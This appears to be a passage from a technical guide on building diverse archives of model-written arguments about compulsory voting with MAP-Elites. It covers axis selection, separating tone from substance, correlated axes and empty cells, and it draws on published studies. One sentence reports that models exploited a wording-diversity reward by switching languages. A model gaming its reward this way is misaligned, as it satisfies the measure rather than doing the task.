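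It tests these ten on new examples by measuring how consistently judges apply each one (using Cohen's kappa), how well the differences identify which model wrote a response, and how well they predict which response raters prefer. It also compares its list with differences named by human annotators and with a predefined list of common criteria. An archive's developer could use similar tests, although an axis can be valuable even if it doesn't predict preferences. For example, if half of readers prefer arguments from duty and half prefer arguments from equality, the axis matters to every reader even though it doesn't predict which response they prefer on average.

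Comparing two models can reveal only how they differ, so it could miss a lean they share, such as the one Zhang and colleagues found. Comparing model-written answers about compulsory voting with arguments written by people would be better. A difference that separates the two could reflect a kind of answer that the model neglects, or only a difference in punctuation.

*Values in the Wild* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, contains a much larger inventory. Researchers used a language model to extract the values Claude expressed in hundreds of thousands of real conversations. They found 3,307 values and sorted them into five broad groups: practical, epistemic, social, protective and personal. A developer could search this taxonomy for values missing from a shorter list, but many common values, such as helpfulness and professionalism, describe good service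 and wouldn't separate arguments about voting. The taxonomy also covers only what one company's models expressed, so a value they rarely express may be missing or hard to find.

### Does a model propose the distinctions it already favours?

The main objection to model-proposed axes is that they may reproduce biases from the model's training. A model trained heavily on psychology might return Schwartz's values under new names. It might also omit a distinction that its training made less prominent, even if that distinction matters to religious or rural readers.

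Some evidence supports this. When Zhang and colleagues asked for diverse answers in general terms, they often got no traditional one. In one test in *VISPA*, six values were selected for each scenario. Harmfulness was among them for 66% of the scenarios, while ubuntu and face were each selected for less than 1%. This may partly reflect the scenarios, since many were health dilemmas in which harm is an obvious concern. But a developer who relied on the selection would almost never get a bin for ubuntu, even though someone had deliberately added it to the pool of values.

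A model can, however, name a position it doesn't favour. A model that writes secular answers by default can still propose an axis from religious to secular, and the search can then request religious answers. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* offers some indirect evidence that a search can move away from its starting axes. To test whether the search could find difficult behaviour by itself, the researchers replaced the four difficult traits with politeness, openness, trust and patience. The final program covered the human range about as well as before (0.70 compared with 0.62). But trust and patience are roughly the opposites of scepticism and frustration, so switching them off may have produced much the same customers. The comparison also had only one run for each starting list, and it reported the two programs' scores but not whether they ended with the same axes.

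The objection is therefore more serious for axes that a model never mentions than for those it proposes, because inspecting the proposed axes alone won't reveal a missing one. A critic can spot uneven bins and loaded names in the axes on the list. For example, an axis from "inclusive" to "exclusionary" builds in a judgement, which a developer can catch by asking people who hold each view whether they accept the label.

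### Checking the proposals

Using several models helps to find missing axes, and the overlap between their lists gives a rough estimate of how many remain. Suppose that, after merging duplicates, one model proposes 12 axes and another proposes 10, with 8 in common. The first model found 8 of the second model's 10, or 80%. If its 12 axes are also 80% of all the relevant ones, the total is

12 × 10 / 8 = 15

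The two lists contain 14 different axes, so only about one seems to be missing. But this estimate assumes that the lists are independent, and models trained on similar texts probably omit similar axes.

Axes proposed by people provide a better comparison. A developer could show people who disagree about compulsory voting pairs of human-written arguments, and ask how the arguments in each pair differ. They should do this before seeing the models' list. If they name 9 axes and 5 of these are among the models' 14, the estimated total rises to

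14 × 9 / 5 ≈ 25

The combined list has 18 axes, and an estimated seven or so remain undiscovered. Comparing only the two models would have made their list look nearly complete. The estimate is crude because some axes are easier to think of than others, but low overlap with people's lists is a clear sign that the models' list is incomplete.

Stability across runs takes less work to test. The developer can repeat the request 20 times and reword the question, for example as "Should voting remain voluntary?" If "who bears the burden" appears in 18 of the 20 runs under each wording, it doesn't depend on a lucky sample or on how the question was framed. An axis that appears only once may still be worth testing, since other methods could miss it. A model can repeat the same bias every time, so stability isn't evidence that readers care about the axis.

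To find out whether they do, the developer can measure how much difference people perceive:

1. Collect pairs of answers with the same stance, value emphasis and tone, and of similar length.
2. Choose 100 pairs that differ on the new axis and 100 that don't.
3. Show them to readers in random order, without the labels.
4. Ask whether something of substance would be lost if the archive kept only one answer from the pair.

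Suppose readers say yes for 60% of the pairs that differ in who bears the burden and for 25% of the others. The gain is 35 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 13 points if the judgements are independent. That would be good evidence for including the axis. If the figures were 30% and 25%, the developer should leave the axis out and use the attempts to improve answers in the existing cells. The readers should include people on both sides of the voting question, because a difference that supporters consider trivial may matter to opponents.

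## Experiments that separate tone from substance

Tone bins are probably the easiest for a search to fill, because a language model can rewrite an answer in a new tone without finding a new argument. An archive can therefore have high coverage but little variety in substance, meaning the stances its answers take and the reasons they give.

### Coverage after collapsing tone

Suppose a grid for the voting question has three stances (yes, no and balanced) and five tones, which makes 15 cells. If a search fills all five "yes" cells, all five "no" cells and two balanced ones, coverage is 12/15, or 80%. The two balanced answers may be the same text in a measured and a warm version. The five answers for each of the other stances could also make a single argument, so an archive that is 80% full might contain just three arguments.

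A developer can check for this by collapsing the tone axis, which means counting a combination of stance and value as covered if it has an answer in any tone:

substance coverage = combinations with at least one answer / all combinations of stance and value

This check needs the value axis because the archive above would score 3/3 on stance alone. With four values, the grid has 60 cells and 12 combinations of stance and value. The table compares two invented archives that each fill 36 cells.

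| Archive | Coverage | Combinations covered | Substance coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every combination in three tones | 60% | 12 of 12 | 100% |
| "Yes" and "no" in up to five tones, nothing balanced | 60% | 8 of 12 | 67% |

Substance coverage is never lower than ordinary coverage, because a covered combination can fill at most five cells. Developers should therefore report both figures and the number of combinations covered for each stance. They can also collapse the QD score by counting only the best answer in each combination. Five restyled copies of an answer, each with a quality of 0.8, add 4.0 to the ordinary score but only 0.8 to the collapsed one.

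### Ways to divide tone

Tone can mean several things, and some of them are hard to change without changing what an answer claims.

| Division | Possible bins | What may change with it |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional register | calm, warm, angry | who gets the blame |
| Formality | casual, plain, formal | length and vocabulary |
| Confidence | tentative, plain, certain | the strength of the claim |
| Directness | conclusion stated first, stated last, implied | how easily a judge finds the stance |
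| Rhetorical appeal | feeling, reasoning, questions | examples and evidence |

Formality is the easiest aspect of tone to separate from substance. "Voting ought to be obligatory" and "Everybody should have to vote" make the same claim. Confidence is harder, because "may reduce inequality" and "will certainly reduce inequality" are different claims, and weak evidence might support only the tentative one. Changing the rhetorical appeal often changes the content as well. An emotional case might describe a nurse who can't leave her shift to vote, a detail that would be irrelevant to an argument about incentives.

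An axis should use only one of these divisions. The bins "measured", "warm" and "forceful" mix emotional register with confidence, so an answer can be both warm and forceful. Sentiment is not in the table because it mixes tone with stance, as the opinions about vegetables showed.

### A debate experiment with assigned rhetoric

*User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) shows how to vary tone in controlled levels. In five-turn conversations, one language model tried to persuade another about the 62 propositions of the Political Compass. The persuading model was given one of three rhetorical strategies and one of three competence levels, and all nine combinations were tested.

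| Assignment | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Pathos | persuade mainly through feeling, such as fear, dignity or the effects on a family |
| Logos | persuade mainly through reasoning, such as causes, trade-offs and evidence |
| Socratic | ask two or three connected questions that expose a contradiction or hidden assumption |
| Low competence | write one or two short, casual sentences based on common sense |
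| Moderate competence | write three to five sentences that connect several premises |
| Expert competence | write five to seven sentences and explain a relevant thinker, theory or historical case |

In the version called Argument mode, the researchers also controlled the substance. For each proposition, they prepared three arguments on each side from each of five political orientations, ranging from radical left to radical right. The persuading model had to adapt its three assigned arguments to the required style and could not add others. An emotional message and a Socratic one could therefore make the same argument.

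The styles were recognisable. Human annotators, who didn't know the assignments, identified the intended rhetoric in 90% of 100 messages and the intended competence in 89%. They also identified the intended stance in 96% of 100 arguments.

The next table shows adjusted differences, in percentage points, from the 89,280 conversations in Argument mode. "Changes sides" covers only conversations in which the two models disagreed at the start.

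| Comparison | Accepts the argument | Changes sides |
|---|---|---|
| Pathos instead of logos | +3.0 | −0.1 |
| Socratic instead of logos | +2.9 | +0.2 |
| Low instead of moderate competence | −8.2 | −4.9 |
| Expert instead of moderate competence | +0.9 | +3.8 |
| Progressive instead of conservative position | +29.4 | +23.7 |

Emotional appeals and questions made models slightly more likely to accept an argument but had no clear effect on whether they changed sides. The position being defended had a much larger effect. If an archive's judge is similarly biased, an answer's stance may affect its score much more than its rhetorical style does. This is only a guess, because accepting an argument in a debate is not the same as scoring its quality.

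The experiment measured how four open-weight models respond, and people may respond differently. In reconstructions of real debates from the website Debate.org, the model preferred the human voters' choice in only 56.9% of cases. The competence levels also change length, formality and content together, since an expert has to bring in a theory or a case. A developer who wants a formality axis should keep length and references the same across its bins.

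Assigning levels in an experiment is useful because some levels and combinations are rare or absent in real debates. In the Debate.org sample, 88.9% of messages relied on logos and 2.5% were Socratic. Ten of the 45 combinations of political orientation, competence and rhetoric never occurred, so the sample provides no evidence of how those combinations perform.

### Measuring meaning apart from wording

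An archive also needs a measure that ignores restyling. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) count two answers as different only if someone who has seen one would benefit from seeing the other. They treat differences in style, tone and length as trivial. They labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by this rule and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. On the other 100, it matched the human labels 79% of the time.

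The program goes through a model's answers one by one and compares each with a random member of every existing group. If the classifier finds a match, the program adds the answer to that group. Otherwise, it starts a new one. Ten answers from GPT-4o formed 2.88 groups on average, and ten from Claude 3.5 Sonnet formed 1.76. Both models date from 2024, so these figures are weak evidence about current models.

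Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, turned this idea into a training method called Darling. It uses a new classifier trained on the same human labels, with an accuracy of 78%. For each prompt, the model writes several answers, and each one earns

reward = quality × share of the other answers that differ from it in meaning

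Suppose two of four answers about compulsory voting make the same equality argument in different words, and the other two each make their own argument. The program multiplies the quality scores of the first two by 2/3 and doesn't change the other scores.

In tests on a Llama model with eight billion parameters, the researchers compared Darling with training for quality alone and with a version that rewards unusual wording.

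| Training | Different meanings in ten answers | Distinct four-word sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.28 | 93.9% |
| Quality only | 2.08 | 92.8% |
| Quality and varied wording | 3.59 | 95.6% |
| Quality and varied meaning (Darling) | 5.49 | 96.0% |

Training for quality alone removed more than half of the different meanings but hardly changed the variety of wording. In a 70-billion-parameter model, the number of different meanings fell from 2.95 to 2.31, while distinct sequences rose from 91.7% to 94.6%. Rewarding varied wording produced almost as much variety in wording as Darling did, but far fewer different meanings. On mathematics problems, models exploited the wording reward by switching languages or commenting on how hard the problem was.

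Darling's lead in variety of meanings may be somewhat inflated, because the classifier used to train it and the one used to grade it learned from the same labels. But this can't explain why quality-only training reduced variety of meanings so much more than variety of wording, since that training didn't use the first classifier.

*Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (Troshin, Saparina and colleagues, 2025) found a similar split in solutions to school mathematics problems, measuring variety of wording separately from variety of calculation steps. With one model, asking for a list of solutions in a single response scored 73.1 for wording and 64.1 for steps. Asking for solutions one at a time, while showing the model its earlier ones, scored 63.4 and 79.8. For four of the five models, the method that gave more varied wording gave less varied steps, though some gaps were tiny. The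 lists also contained fewer solutions, which left less room for repetition.

### What similarity scores miss

Embeddings are a less reliable test of whether answers share an idea, because they can also reflect style. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 answers per model to each of 100 open-ended requests. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to a request was above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. The researchers concluded that models converge on the same ideas with small changes in phrasing.

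Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that answers to the same request look similar even when their ideas differ. For example, one metaphor might compare time to a river and another to a thief. Among pairs with different ideas, 20% or 32% had a similarity above 0.8, depending on how they identified different ideas. The original study's pairs passed that threshold two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but a high score is weak evidence that two particular answers share an idea.

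Low similarity can mislead too. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, their measure of how many directions the answers spread over in embedding space rose from 43.7 to 120.2. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which was not statistically significant. The labelling model failed to classify about twice as many of the poetic answers, so it may have missed some new ideas. Still, a developer who measured an archive only by its embeddings could mistake more colourful writing for more arguments.

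Changing the formula for diversity solves only part of the problem. In *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained a model to recommend cities and rewarded varied answers. When the reward was the average distance between embeddings, two cities dominated, because two distant clusters are enough to produce a high average. Rewarding the volume spanned by the embeddings gave a wider range of cities, since an exact copy reduces the volume to zero. But the same answer in a different tone can still add volume if tone affects the embedding.

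### Heated language and one-sided coverage

A judge can score tone and substance separately. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions per topic, from charged liberal to charged conservative. A GPT-5 model grades the answers on five kinds of bias. One is "user escalation", language that amplifies the prompt's political slant. Another is "asymmetric coverage", favouring one perspective or omitting others when several are legitimate and the user hasn't asked for one side. Under OpenAI's standard, a model may mirror the user's tone, but its reasoning, coverage and facts must stay neutral.

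Suppose someone asks angrily why the government wants to drag people to the polls. A calm answer that gives only the case against compulsory voting has a coverage problem, while one that calls the idea outrageous and then sets out both sides fairly has an escalation problem.

The three most common kinds of bias were escalation, asymmetric coverage, and presenting political opinions as the model's own. Charged prompts produced more bias than neutral ones, and charged liberal prompts had the strongest effect. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower on bias than their predecessors, but OpenAI was testing its own models and used one of them as the grader.

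An archive needs a different standard for coverage. An answer in the "yes" bin is supposed to argue one side, so leaving out the other side is a fault only in a balanced answer or in the archive as a whole. OpenAI's definition of escalation also doesn't work as a tone label, because it includes reinforcing the prompt's political framing. A judge labeling tone should look only at the wording, such as insults and exclamations.

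### The case for and against a tone axis

The main argument for a tone axis is that tone affects who will accept an answer. Elbouanani and colleagues cite work by Luu, Tan and Smith, who found that factual and emotional appeals vary in effectiveness across audiences. Readers who stop because of the tone never reach the argument. Without a tone axis, a judge biased toward measured prose would also gradually remove answers in other tones. Some tones also imply claims, as a tone of certainty does about the evidence, so an archive that ignores tone loses some substance too.

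With a budget of 2,000 attempts, however, splitting each cell into five tone bins would cut the average from about 167 attempts per cell to 33. A tone axis also rewards restyling more than new arguments, because filling four empty cells with restyled copies adds four times as much to the QD score as filling one with a new argument of the same quality.

A developer can get most of the benefit of an axis for formality or emotional register without adding one, by searching over stance and value and then restyling the 12 elites. Writing each in four other tones takes only 48 rewrites. This works less well for confidence and rhetorical appeal, because a new version may need stronger evidence or a different example. If readers care about differences in confidence or rhetorical appeal, an axis with two or three bins is easier to justify.

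### The restyling test

Whatever the design, a developer should check that the judge's stance and value labels don't depend on tone:

1. Take a sample of answers from every tone bin, with their stance and value labels.
2. Have a different model rewrite each one in a neutral tone, keeping every claim, reason and example, and the degree of certainty.
3. Have the judge label the rewritten answers without seeing the originals.
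4. Have it label the originals again, to measure how often labels change by chance.
5. Have people read the pairs whose labels changed.

Some labels will change even if tone has no influence. When Elbouanani and colleagues adapted messages from real debates to address a model, annotators found that 93% kept their stance, argument and supporting information. Suppose neutral rewriting is equally faithful, and the judge gives the same stance label 95% of the time when it labels an answer twice. If the errors are independent, about 0.93 × 0.95 = 88% of labels should stay the same, or more if some unfaithful rewrites keep their stance. A result of 90% would be no cause for concern, but 70% would suggest that tone influences the labels. Changing the tone may alter more than those adaptations did, so people should also check a sample of pairs whose labels stayed the same.

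The changed pairs help show what went wrong. The judge may have counted anger as opposition, in which case its instructions need revising, or the rewriting model may have dropped a reason. With sarcasm, the stance depends on the tone. "What a splendid idea, fining people for being busy" opposes the law, but a neutral version that keeps the literal praise would support it.

The neutral versions can also show whether answers in different tone cells make different arguments. Collapsing the tone axis can't show this, because five separate equality arguments for compulsory voting would count as one combination. The developer could group the neutral versions with a meaning classifier like the one in *NoveltyBench*. If the classifier is right about 79% of pairs and its errors are independent, it would sort five copies of one argument into about 1.7 groups on average, and five different arguments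 into about 3.5. That is accurate enough to compare large archives, but for 60 elites it would be better to have people group the neutral versions by hand.

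## Correlated axes and combinations that no good answer can fill

A language model can usually change an answer's tone without changing its argument, but a new combination of stance and value needs a new argument. Some of these combinations are rare among people. Surveys find that values partly predict political positions, so we would expect people who put liberty first to oppose compulsory voting more often than others. But a writer can still defend compulsory voting on grounds of liberty, for example by arguing that a legal duty to vote makes it harder for employers to keep their staff from the polls. A developer who relied only on surveys might leave that combination out of the grid and never see the argument.

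### Measuring how far two axes overlap

Let *pᵢⱼ* be the share of answers in bin *i* of one axis and bin *j* of the other, and let *aᵢ* and *bⱼ* be the shares in each bin when we look at one axis at a time. If the axes are independent, *pᵢⱼ* equals *aᵢbⱼ* in every cell. Two measures show how far the real shares depart from this, and a third turns the spread of the answers into a number of cells:

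mutual information = Σ *pᵢⱼ* ln(*pᵢⱼ* / *aᵢbⱼ*)

Cramér's V = √[ Σ (*pᵢⱼ* − *aᵢbⱼ*)² / *aᵢbⱼ* ÷ (*m* − 1) ]

effective number of cells = exp(−Σ *pᵢⱼ* ln *pᵢⱼ*)

Here *m* is the number of bins on the axis with fewer. Mutual information measures how much knowing an answer's stance reduces uncertainty about its value. Cramér's V runs from 0 for independent axes to 1 when one axis fully determines the other. The expression inside the last exponential is the joint entropy, and the exponential equals the number of equally common cells that would give the same entropy.

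Suppose both axes have five bins, and 80% of answers are spread evenly over the five cells on the diagonal, where each stance meets its usual value. Each of these cells holds 16% of the answers. The other 20% are spread evenly over the remaining 20 cells, at 1% each. The joint entropy is

−5 × 0.16 × ln 0.16 − 20 × 0.01 × ln 0.01 = 2.39

and exp(2.39) is about 11, so the grid has 25 cells but only 11 effective ones. The table shows how the measures change with the share on the diagonal.

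| Share on the diagonal | Mutual information | Cramér's V | Effective cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (independent axes) | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| 50% | 0.22 | 0.38 | 20 |
| 80% | 0.83 | 0.75 | 11 |
| 100% | 1.61 | 1 | 5 |

The effective number of cells can be low because the axes overlap or because some positions on an axis are rare. If 90% of answers support compulsory voting and the answers on each side divide evenly among four values, the axes are independent, but the effective number is 5.5 rather than eight because few answers oppose it. A developer should therefore also report Cramér's V or the mutual information.

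Small samples also make unrelated axes look related. With 100 answers on two independent five-bin axes, Cramér's V averages about 0.2. Shuffling the value labels many times and recalculating V each time shows how much of the result is noise.

The answers used to measure correlation between axes must come from people or ordinary sampling, not from the finished archive. A full archive has one answer in every cell, so its axes always look independent. The judge can also make stance and values look more strongly linked than they are, if it guesses an answer's values from its stance.

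The effective number reflects how often each combination occurs, not how many cells a search can fill. In the example, 2,000 answers would put about 20 in each of the rare cells, enough to fill them all if the answers are good.

### Five reasons for an empty cell

An empty cell can have several causes, and they call for different responses.

| Cause | Example | Diagnostic |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction in terms | "yes" without exceptions, resting on a value defined as "freedom from legal duties" | compare the definitions of the two bins |
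| No reasonable argument | "yes", resting on pleasure, because queuing to vote is fun | collect the best attempts of models and people, and have blind raters score them |
| Generator habit | "no", resting on equality, when the model argues from liberty by default | request that combination by name |
| Judge halo | the model writes the equality argument, but the judge labels it "liberty" | have people relabel a sample of the "no, liberty" answers |
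| Low search effort | a combination that turns up once in 1,000 answers | run the search for longer and with other random seeds |

Rewriting a definition often removes a contradiction. If the liberty bin covers any appeal to personal freedom, the argument about employers fits it. In the last row, 2,000 answers would miss the combination 14% of the time, so a cell left empty after one run is only weak evidence that no good answer can fill it. Mouret and Clune therefore pool results when they measure how reliably an algorithm finds good solutions, leaving out only cells that no run of any algorithm has filled.

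Comparing definitions and relabelling old answers are cheap, so they should come first. For cells that are still empty, a developer could test directly whether a good answer exists:

1. Ask three models for ten answers each, naming both the stance and the value. Ask a few people who hold the position to write answers too.
2. Mix these answers with elites from filled cells.
3. Have people label the stance and value of each answer and rate its quality, without knowing what the writer was asked for.
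4. Have new raters score the best answer again, because the top score among 30 or more is partly luck.

If the raters put an answer in the intended cell and rate it highly, the cell was empty because of the generator, the judge or the search. If the raters and the judge both place it elsewhere, the argument may have drifted towards a more familiar value. If they place it correctly but rate it poorly, there may be no reasonable argument for that cell, or the writers may have lacked skill.

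*Persona Generators* gives a reason not to give up after a general request. When Paglieri and colleagues asked a model for diverse personas, the results clustered around stereotypes and missed unusual combinations of traits. Their evolved program produced more varied personas, and model judges rejected few of them. Most of those rejected were only slightly implausible, such as a medical student with the financial skills of a hedge-fund manager.

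### Moral reframing

Research on moral reframing offers some evidence that unusual combinations can make good answers. Moral reframing means arguing for a position using the values of people who usually oppose it. *Willingness to Use Moral Reframing* (Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla, 2024) describes a 2013 experiment in which Feinberg and Willer presented environmental protection as a matter of purity, with pollution as contamination. Conservatives who read this message expressed about as much concern for the environment as liberals did.

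Feinberg and Willer extended the idea to four other issues in 2015. They gave conservatives arguments for same-sex marriage and national health insurance, and liberals arguments for high military spending and for making English the official language. For each issue, they compared an argument based on the audience's values with one based on the values of the policy's usual supporters. Stanford News (2015) reported that arguments based on the audience's values were significantly more persuasive on all four issues. For example, an argument from fairness and equality was less effective at persuading conservatives to support same-sex marriage than one based on conservative values.

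People rarely write such arguments unprompted. When Feinberg and Willer asked participants to persuade their political opponents, fewer than 10% appealed to the opponents' values. A collection of human arguments could therefore lack a combination of stance and values that would work well if someone wrote it.

Later results are mixed. Jansson and Strimling (2025), in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, consider the 2015 results inconclusive on whether conservatives also respond to arguments from care and fairness. They ran a larger test with nine positions, including support for universal healthcare and opposition to pornography. In it, 375 Americans rated their agreement with each position from −100 to 100, and again a week later. Before the second rating, some participants read a short argument for each position from care or fairness, some read one from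 loyalty, authority or purity, and the rest read nothing. The table gives the average change in agreement.

| Argument | Conservatives | Liberals |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.5 | −3.3 |
| Care or fairness | +5.7 | +5.6 |
| Loyalty, authority or purity | +4.5 | −5.5 |

Compared with no argument, arguments based on care and fairness moved both liberals and conservatives by about nine points. Arguments based on loyalty, authority and purity moved conservatives by eight points and had no significant effect on liberals. These averages mix familiar combinations, such as purity and a ban on pornography, with unusual ones, such as national strength and universal healthcare. The results for single issues were too noisy to show whether the unusual arguments worked as well as the familiar ones.

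For an archive, the texts matter as much as the averages. Jansson and Strimling wrote arguments for all 18 combinations of position and value group, and GPT-4 identified the intended values in every one. This is encouraging for using models as judges, but these cases were easy because the arguments used each foundation's typical vocabulary.

Other studies add to the mixed picture:

- In *Moral reframing of messages about mask-wearing during the COVID-19 pandemic*, conservatives watched videos that appealed to loyalty and liberty. According to Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla, this weakened their beliefs against masks for at least a week.
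- *Morally Reframed Arguments Can Affect Support for Political Candidates* tested arguments about the two main candidates in the 2016 American presidential election. In its second experiment, the predicted interactions were not significant on two of three measures, and were only marginal on the third.
- In one experiment in *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, moral arguments for using AI in healthcare changed liberals' support but not conservatives'.

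Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla cite five further papers with null or partial results. They also report Feinberg and Willer's suggestion that some of these messages failed because of how the researchers wrote them. That may be true, but it makes the theory harder to test, since anyone can blame the wording for a failure. *The Argument and Some Objections*, a set of lecture notes, adds that if the evidence that cultures differ in their moral psychology is weak, it is unclear why reframing seems to work at all.

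An archive doesn't depend on the answer to that puzzle, but its arguments need to be sound as well as persuasive. Jansson and Strimling's purity argument for universal healthcare refers to "purifying America" from diseases spread by people without insurance. It might persuade some readers and still fail a quality standard, because it stigmatises the people the policy is meant to help. Given the experiments, developers have good reason to try unusual combinations, but they still have to judge every answer on its merits.

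### What to do about overlapping axes

The simplest remedy is to drop one of the axes. In the five-bin example, stance alone would still separate the five common combinations, but the 20 rare ones would then compete with them, and most would be lost. Dropping an axis is reasonable when readers see no substantive difference between its bins, even if its correlation with the other axis is low. Merging two bins does less damage. A developer could merge "duty" and "obedience to the law" if readers can't tell the two kinds of argument apart.

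Experiments with game levels show the benefits and drawbacks of adding an axis. Alvarez, Dahlskog and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Constrained MAP-Elites*, generated dungeon rooms using each of the 21 possible pairs of seven axes. The searches reached about 52% of each pair's space on average, so large gaps are normal even with two axes. Some combinations were hard to fill well, such as a symmetrical room with few separate areas. When the number of areas wasn't an axis, the search still produced rooms across the full range of area counts, but they weren't good. Using all seven axes at once created 78,125 cells and lowered average quality from 0.89 to 0.78.

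Numerical axes can be rotated. If stance *s* and value *v* are scores with equal variance, the new axes

*u* = (*s* + *v*) / √2 and *w* = (*s* − *v*) / √2

are uncorrelated. However, each bin on *u* mixes several stances with several values, so nobody can see at a glance whether the archive covers both sides. Rotation can also create impossible cells. If *s* and *v* each run from −1 to 1, the possible answers form a square with an area of 4. After rotation, a rectangular grid that contains the square has an area of 8, and half of it lies outside the possible range. Named values such as equality and duty can't be rotated at all.

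A developer can also define the values separately for each stance. The bins for "yes" might be equality, duty and legitimacy, and those for "no" might be liberty, fair burdens and informed voting. This suits questions on which the two sides talk about different things, but the developer may be building a stereotype into the grid. The "yes" list has no place for the liberty argument about employers, and the "no" list has none for the argument that badly informed citizens have a duty to abstain. An "other" bin for each stance would hold both arguments. Each stance should also have the same number of bins.

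Masking a cell means declaring it out of bounds before or during the search. Masking changes coverage without adding any answers. If a search fills 42 of 60 cells, coverage is 70%, but masking ten of the empty cells raises it to 84%. The developer should report both figures and list the masked cells.

With a quality floor, the search stores an answer only if its score reaches a minimum, and the developer accepts whatever gaps remain. Nobody has to guess beforehand which cells are impossible. Gaps waste little computation in ordinary MAP-Elites because the search picks parents only from filled cells. They waste more if the program keeps requesting answers for empty cells, but a limit on requests per cell can cap the waste. With a limit of 30, ten impossible cells would use up 300 of 2,000 attempts.

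A floor can exclude good answers if the quality score is biased against them. In Alvarez and colleagues' experiments, rooms scored higher the more they resembled the designer's draft, because the quality function took its targets from that draft. A judge biased toward familiar arguments would similarly score unusual combinations below the floor. People should therefore read the best rejected answer for each gap. With that check, a floor is a better default than a mask, and the developer can reserve masks for combinations that are contradictory by definition.

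### Keeping flawed answers while the search repairs them

A strict floor has one drawback, which is that the search throws away promising drafts. Constrained MAP-Elites keeps them apart from the acceptable answers. Khalifa, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Talakat*, developed it to design levels for games in which the player dodges huge numbers of bullets. They combined MAP-Elites with an older method, the feasible-infeasible two-population algorithm. "Infeasible" here describes a solution that breaks a rule, not a cell that nothing can fill. For answers about voting, the method would work as follows:

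1. Check each new answer against fixed rules, such as "makes no false factual claim" and "gives a reason that supports its stance".
2. Measure its place on the axes to find its cell.
3. If it passes every rule, add it to the cell's feasible group, where answers compete on quality. If it fails, add it to the infeasible group, where answers compete on how close they come to passing.
4. Pick parents from both groups. A rewritten answer may land in another group or another cell.
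5. When a cell is over capacity, discard its weakest answers, starting with the infeasible ones.

Suppose an equality argument against compulsory voting relies on an invented statistic about fines. Ordinary MAP-Elites with a floor would discard the argument. The constrained version keeps it as a parent, and a later rewrite may remove the statistic and leave a sound argument. Only the best feasible answer in each cell goes into the final archive.

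Khalifa and colleagues turned to this design after plain MAP-Elites gave poor results. Some of the levels it produced could create millions of bullet sources in a fraction of a second, which slowed the search. They didn't publish figures for plain MAP-Elites, so we don't know how much the second group helped.

Other researchers have changed how they score each group. *A Markovian Framing of WaveFunctionCollapse for Procedurally Generating Aesthetically Complex Environments* (2025) describes a variant by Liapis and others that rewards novelty and so explores the feasible designs more broadly. *Surrogate Infeasible Fitness Acquirement FI-2Pop for Procedural Content Generation* (2022) introduces a new way of scoring the infeasible group and applies it to constrained MAP-Elites.

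The second group may matter less for text than for game levels, because a language model can often repair a draft once someone points out the error. But it helps explain gaps. If a cell has 40 infeasible answers and no feasible one, it has had plenty of attempts, and people should check which rule the answers keep breaking. The rules also apply equally to every cell, unlike a mask, which targets particular combinations.

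### Forcing cells or masking them

Requiring an answer in every cell can produce strawmen, weak arguments that misrepresent what a side believes. A model that has to fill the cell for "yes" and liberty might write, "Forcing people to vote makes them free." Critics of the law could easily mock this, and supporters wouldn't recognise it as their view. The damage is worse if forced answers are concentrated on one side. In the 60-cell grid, each stance has 12 cells. If six of the "no" cells hold forced answers and a model is trained equally on all the elites, half of its examples of unconditional opposition will be poor.

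Filling every cell can also create false balance, a risk Sorensen and colleagues noted when the range of reasonable answers is badly drawn. A full grid gives a far-fetched argument as much space as a serious one. A quality label helps human readers, but a training program that ignores it will treat the two arguments alike.

The opposite risk with masking is that a developer may mistake a minority position for an impossible one. If 3% of people hold a certain combination of stance and value, a group of 20 randomly chosen participants has a 54% chance of including none of them. Which combinations are rare also depends on who writes the answers. In a pilot study with 88 people, Jansson and Strimling found that liberals relied more on care and fairness than conservatives did when both groups were asked to argue for the same ten positions.

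A mask may also worsen the results in neighbouring cells. Mouret and Clune traced the ancestry of four elites in an experiment with neural networks and found that the lineages often passed through distant parts of the map. A clumsy liberty argument for compulsory voting could likewise be the starting point for a good one. Such detours are less necessary for text, because an answer for a particular cell can be requested directly, but it is still safer to hide doubtful cells from the final archive than to close them during the search.

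Leaving a cell open by mistake wastes some attempts and may let in a bad answer, which a reviewer can find and delete. A reviewer reading the answers won't notice a cell closed by mistake, because it contains none. This is a strong reason to leave cells open at first, provided that people review the elites before anyone trains a model on them. Without that review, the quality floor has to be stricter, which will leave more cells empty.

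### Who decides which cells are acceptable

Different people are qualified to judge different parts of the decision. The developer can identify contradictions in terms from the written definitions, and election researchers can check factual claims. People who hold a value should judge whether an argument represents it fairly, since advocates may borrow values they don't share. Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla asked 249 American liberals to choose a message that would persuade conservatives to protect the environment, and 73% picked the one based on conservative values because they thought it would work. On average, though, participants felt that the message based on liberal values was truer to themselves.

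A majority vote is a poor way to decide whether an argument is reasonable, because the majority could vote a minority's position out of the archive. The developer could instead recruit a panel with members from each side of the voting question, and mask a cell only if every side agrees that it has no reasonable answer. A small group could then keep a cell open, but any answer placed in it would still have to meet the quality floor and any safety rules.

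The developer remains responsible for the result and should publish the list of gaps, with a reason and the best rejected answer for each. Anyone who thinks a gap is unjustified could then submit a better answer for blind rating.
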